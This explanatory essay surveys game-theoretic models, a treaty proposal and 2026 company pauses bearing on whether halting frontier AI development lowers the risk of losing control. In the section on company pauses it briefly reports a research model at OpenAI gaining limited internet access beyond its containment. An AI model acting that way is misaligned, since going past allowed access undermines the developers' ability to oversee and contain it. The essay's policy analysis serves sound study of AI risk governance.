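Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the scenario, six months behind the first. At the start, about 81% of the second country's progress comes from picking up the first country's discoveries. If the first country halts, those discoveries run out, so the second needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

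A country can therefore lower the risk by pausing alone. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the worldwide risk of losing control falls from 80% to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% reached if both countries pause for 12 months. The advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, but a leader pausing alone for that long would lose its lead.

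The decisive assumption is that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its superior AI to contain its rival's. The table shows what happens without this assumption.

| | First country to finish ends both dangers | Other country carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

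The figures in the last column are so high partly because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the follower learned equally fast, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone would be 62% instead of 94%. A country that pauses therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, even with a rival.

Some ways of slowing down increase the risk. If one ignores the rival, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%. But if the rival is racing, the same cap raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader near the end, when models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to catch up.

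The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half Gan's figure.

An agreement also becomes harder to keep as it gets older. Computing power continues to grow during a pause in training, so a country that cheats later can move faster. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. Inspectors would have less and less time to detect cheating, and at some point the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries.

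In Gan's example, that point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These dates rest on invented figures for what each government gains from cooperating, cheating or racing. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead, an agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It isn't workable earlier because a race would be so dangerous that neither country could credibly threaten to resume it if the other cheated.

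The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, much larger gains from cooperation, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

It seems natural to expect that countries would stop racing if the likely result were bad enough for all of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Imagine two developers, each able to release a system with an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to whoever releases it first and nothing to the other. Releasing it costs 10, and a disaster costs each of them 1,000. The expected results for one developer are

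release first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

let the rival release first: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Releasing first is better by 70, although the expected result is terrible. If a disaster meant a loss of 10,000, the results would be −1,930 for releasing first and −2,000 for not doing so, still a difference of 70. The loss cancels out because both developers suffer it whoever causes the disaster.

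This depends on the winner taking nearly everything and on the rival releasing its system anyway, at the same risk. If neither released anything, both would get 0, which is much better than −130. So Tan's model is a good argument against relying on fear or on one developer's restraint, but it does not show that an enforced agreement would fail. Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the prize unchanged, and proposes sharing it. In this example, the loser would need a guaranteed 49% of the prize before competing developers would make the same decision as a planner acting for both.

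Tan would also require developers to post a deposit that they lose if they release an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice one developer's loss from a disaster to remove the problem entirely. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless releases.

People who worry most about AI may even have the strongest reason to hurry. If a developer believes that its system has an 80% chance of being safe but a rival's has only a 70% chance, letting the rival go first is worth −300, and the advantage of releasing first grows from 70 to 170. This additional 100 does increase with the size of the disaster. Tan sees such reasoning in Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

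*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. In its model, a state can either race or pause. Racing makes it faster but carries a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, while pausing carries no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control harms both states by an amount C.

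For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formula makes a joint pause stable if

C ≥ (0.777 × 0.5) ÷ 0.15 − 1 ≈ 1.6.

Here 0.5 is each state's chance of losing an even race, 0.15 is the risk from racing, and 0.777 reflects the speed gained by cutting corners. So if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C ≥ 1.6), neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. But a state would pause while the other raced only if C were above about 8.9. Between these values, both a joint pause and a race are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

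Most people would probably put human extinction far above 1.6 on this scale, but the model depends on how bad governments believe it would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, citing the AI safety summits and institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is fairly weak evidence, since a government can easily found a safety institute and continue to race.

The two models differ mainly over whether a state's own pause changes the chance of disaster. In Tan's model, a pause makes no difference because the rival releases an equally dangerous system. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause lowers the risk because a state that pauses and still wins produces a perfectly safe system. Since their model assumes that a pause makes AI safe, their result is not evidence that it would, but it does show that states could have selfish reasons to keep to a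 pause that works.

### What a treaty would have to control

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to make such a pause enforceable. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitors those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and below the estimated 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

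Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. The proposal cites an estimate that the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2.43 × 10^26 operations today. The coalition would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

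The treaty depends on dangerous AI continuing to need thousands of specialized chips that inspectors can find. It would fail if someone discovered a method that worked on ordinary computers. The proposal acknowledges this, and also that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Restrictions on research could also do harm if officials used them to silence critics or to stop useful work that merely resembled the banned kind.

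### How a pause could backfire

In the abstract of his timing paper, Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". The dangers he and others describe have several causes, and some are easier to avoid than others.

**Unused computing power.** Chip makers would keep producing chips during a pause in training, so developers might leap ahead when it ended. Gan finds that this leap can lower the risk. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. But this calculation assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If haste adds danger, even the early pause could raise the risk. A government could prevent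 the leap by limiting how much computing power companies may use for development after the restart, as learn-then-replay does.

Bostrom also fears that a pause would push development into secret programs, where outsiders could not check its safety. The treaty proposal argues for acting early, on the grounds that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but states may build them as they come to see how much power AI could give them. This makes secrecy a stronger objection to planning a pause for later than to starting one now.

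**Lost safety research.** A badly designed pause could stop the safety research that was supposed to justify it. One option from the AI Futures Project would give all computing power to customers. In Gan's scenario, labs under that option learn about safety less than a quarter as fast as they would if the computing power taken from development went to safety research. A government could require companies to use that power for safety research, but inspectors may find it hard to distinguish from capability work, since both can involve training models and studying the results.

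A pause could fail politically if a short pause became permanent or an agreement collapsed suddenly. The treaty proposal acknowledges that leaders could one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A race that began this way might be even less careful than the present one. Monitoring that both sides trusted would make this less likely, but no design can eliminate the risk.

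### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

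These improvements in containment show that a developer can repair a specific weakness in as little as 11 days. But OpenAI might have made them without stopping, so they are only modest evidence that the pause itself helped. Tan predicts that accidents short of a catastrophe will not slow the race, because they leave the prize unchanged. The episode is a small exception, but a company probably would not lose the prize by pausing for 11 days.

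In September, Amodei made a broader case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarizes it, he argued that slowing capability gains could allow another year or two for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models. He also argued that current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this grounds for optimism, but not a number a regulator could rely on.

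Amodei published a second part on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also announced a delay at Anthropic. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the internal settings a thief would need to copy it. He says that no incident prompted the delay.

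Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over China. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals had not stopped.

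As a rough estimate based on Gan's assumptions, the risk of losing control would fall from 75% to 74.7% if a three-day delay gave the whole industry three more days of safety research. A six-week delay across the industry would lower it to about 71%. A company that pauses alone therefore bears nearly all of the burden of its delay, while the world gets only a small part of the extra time.

That comparison leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous systems arrive. Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.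 These measures may matter more than the delay.

Mowshowitz (2026), who wants more caution, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei believes, a company could do everything he proposes and still build a system it cannot control.

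Critics of pausing worry about losing the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned in October 2025 that a ban by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a serious objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a six-week delay or to a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can enforce.
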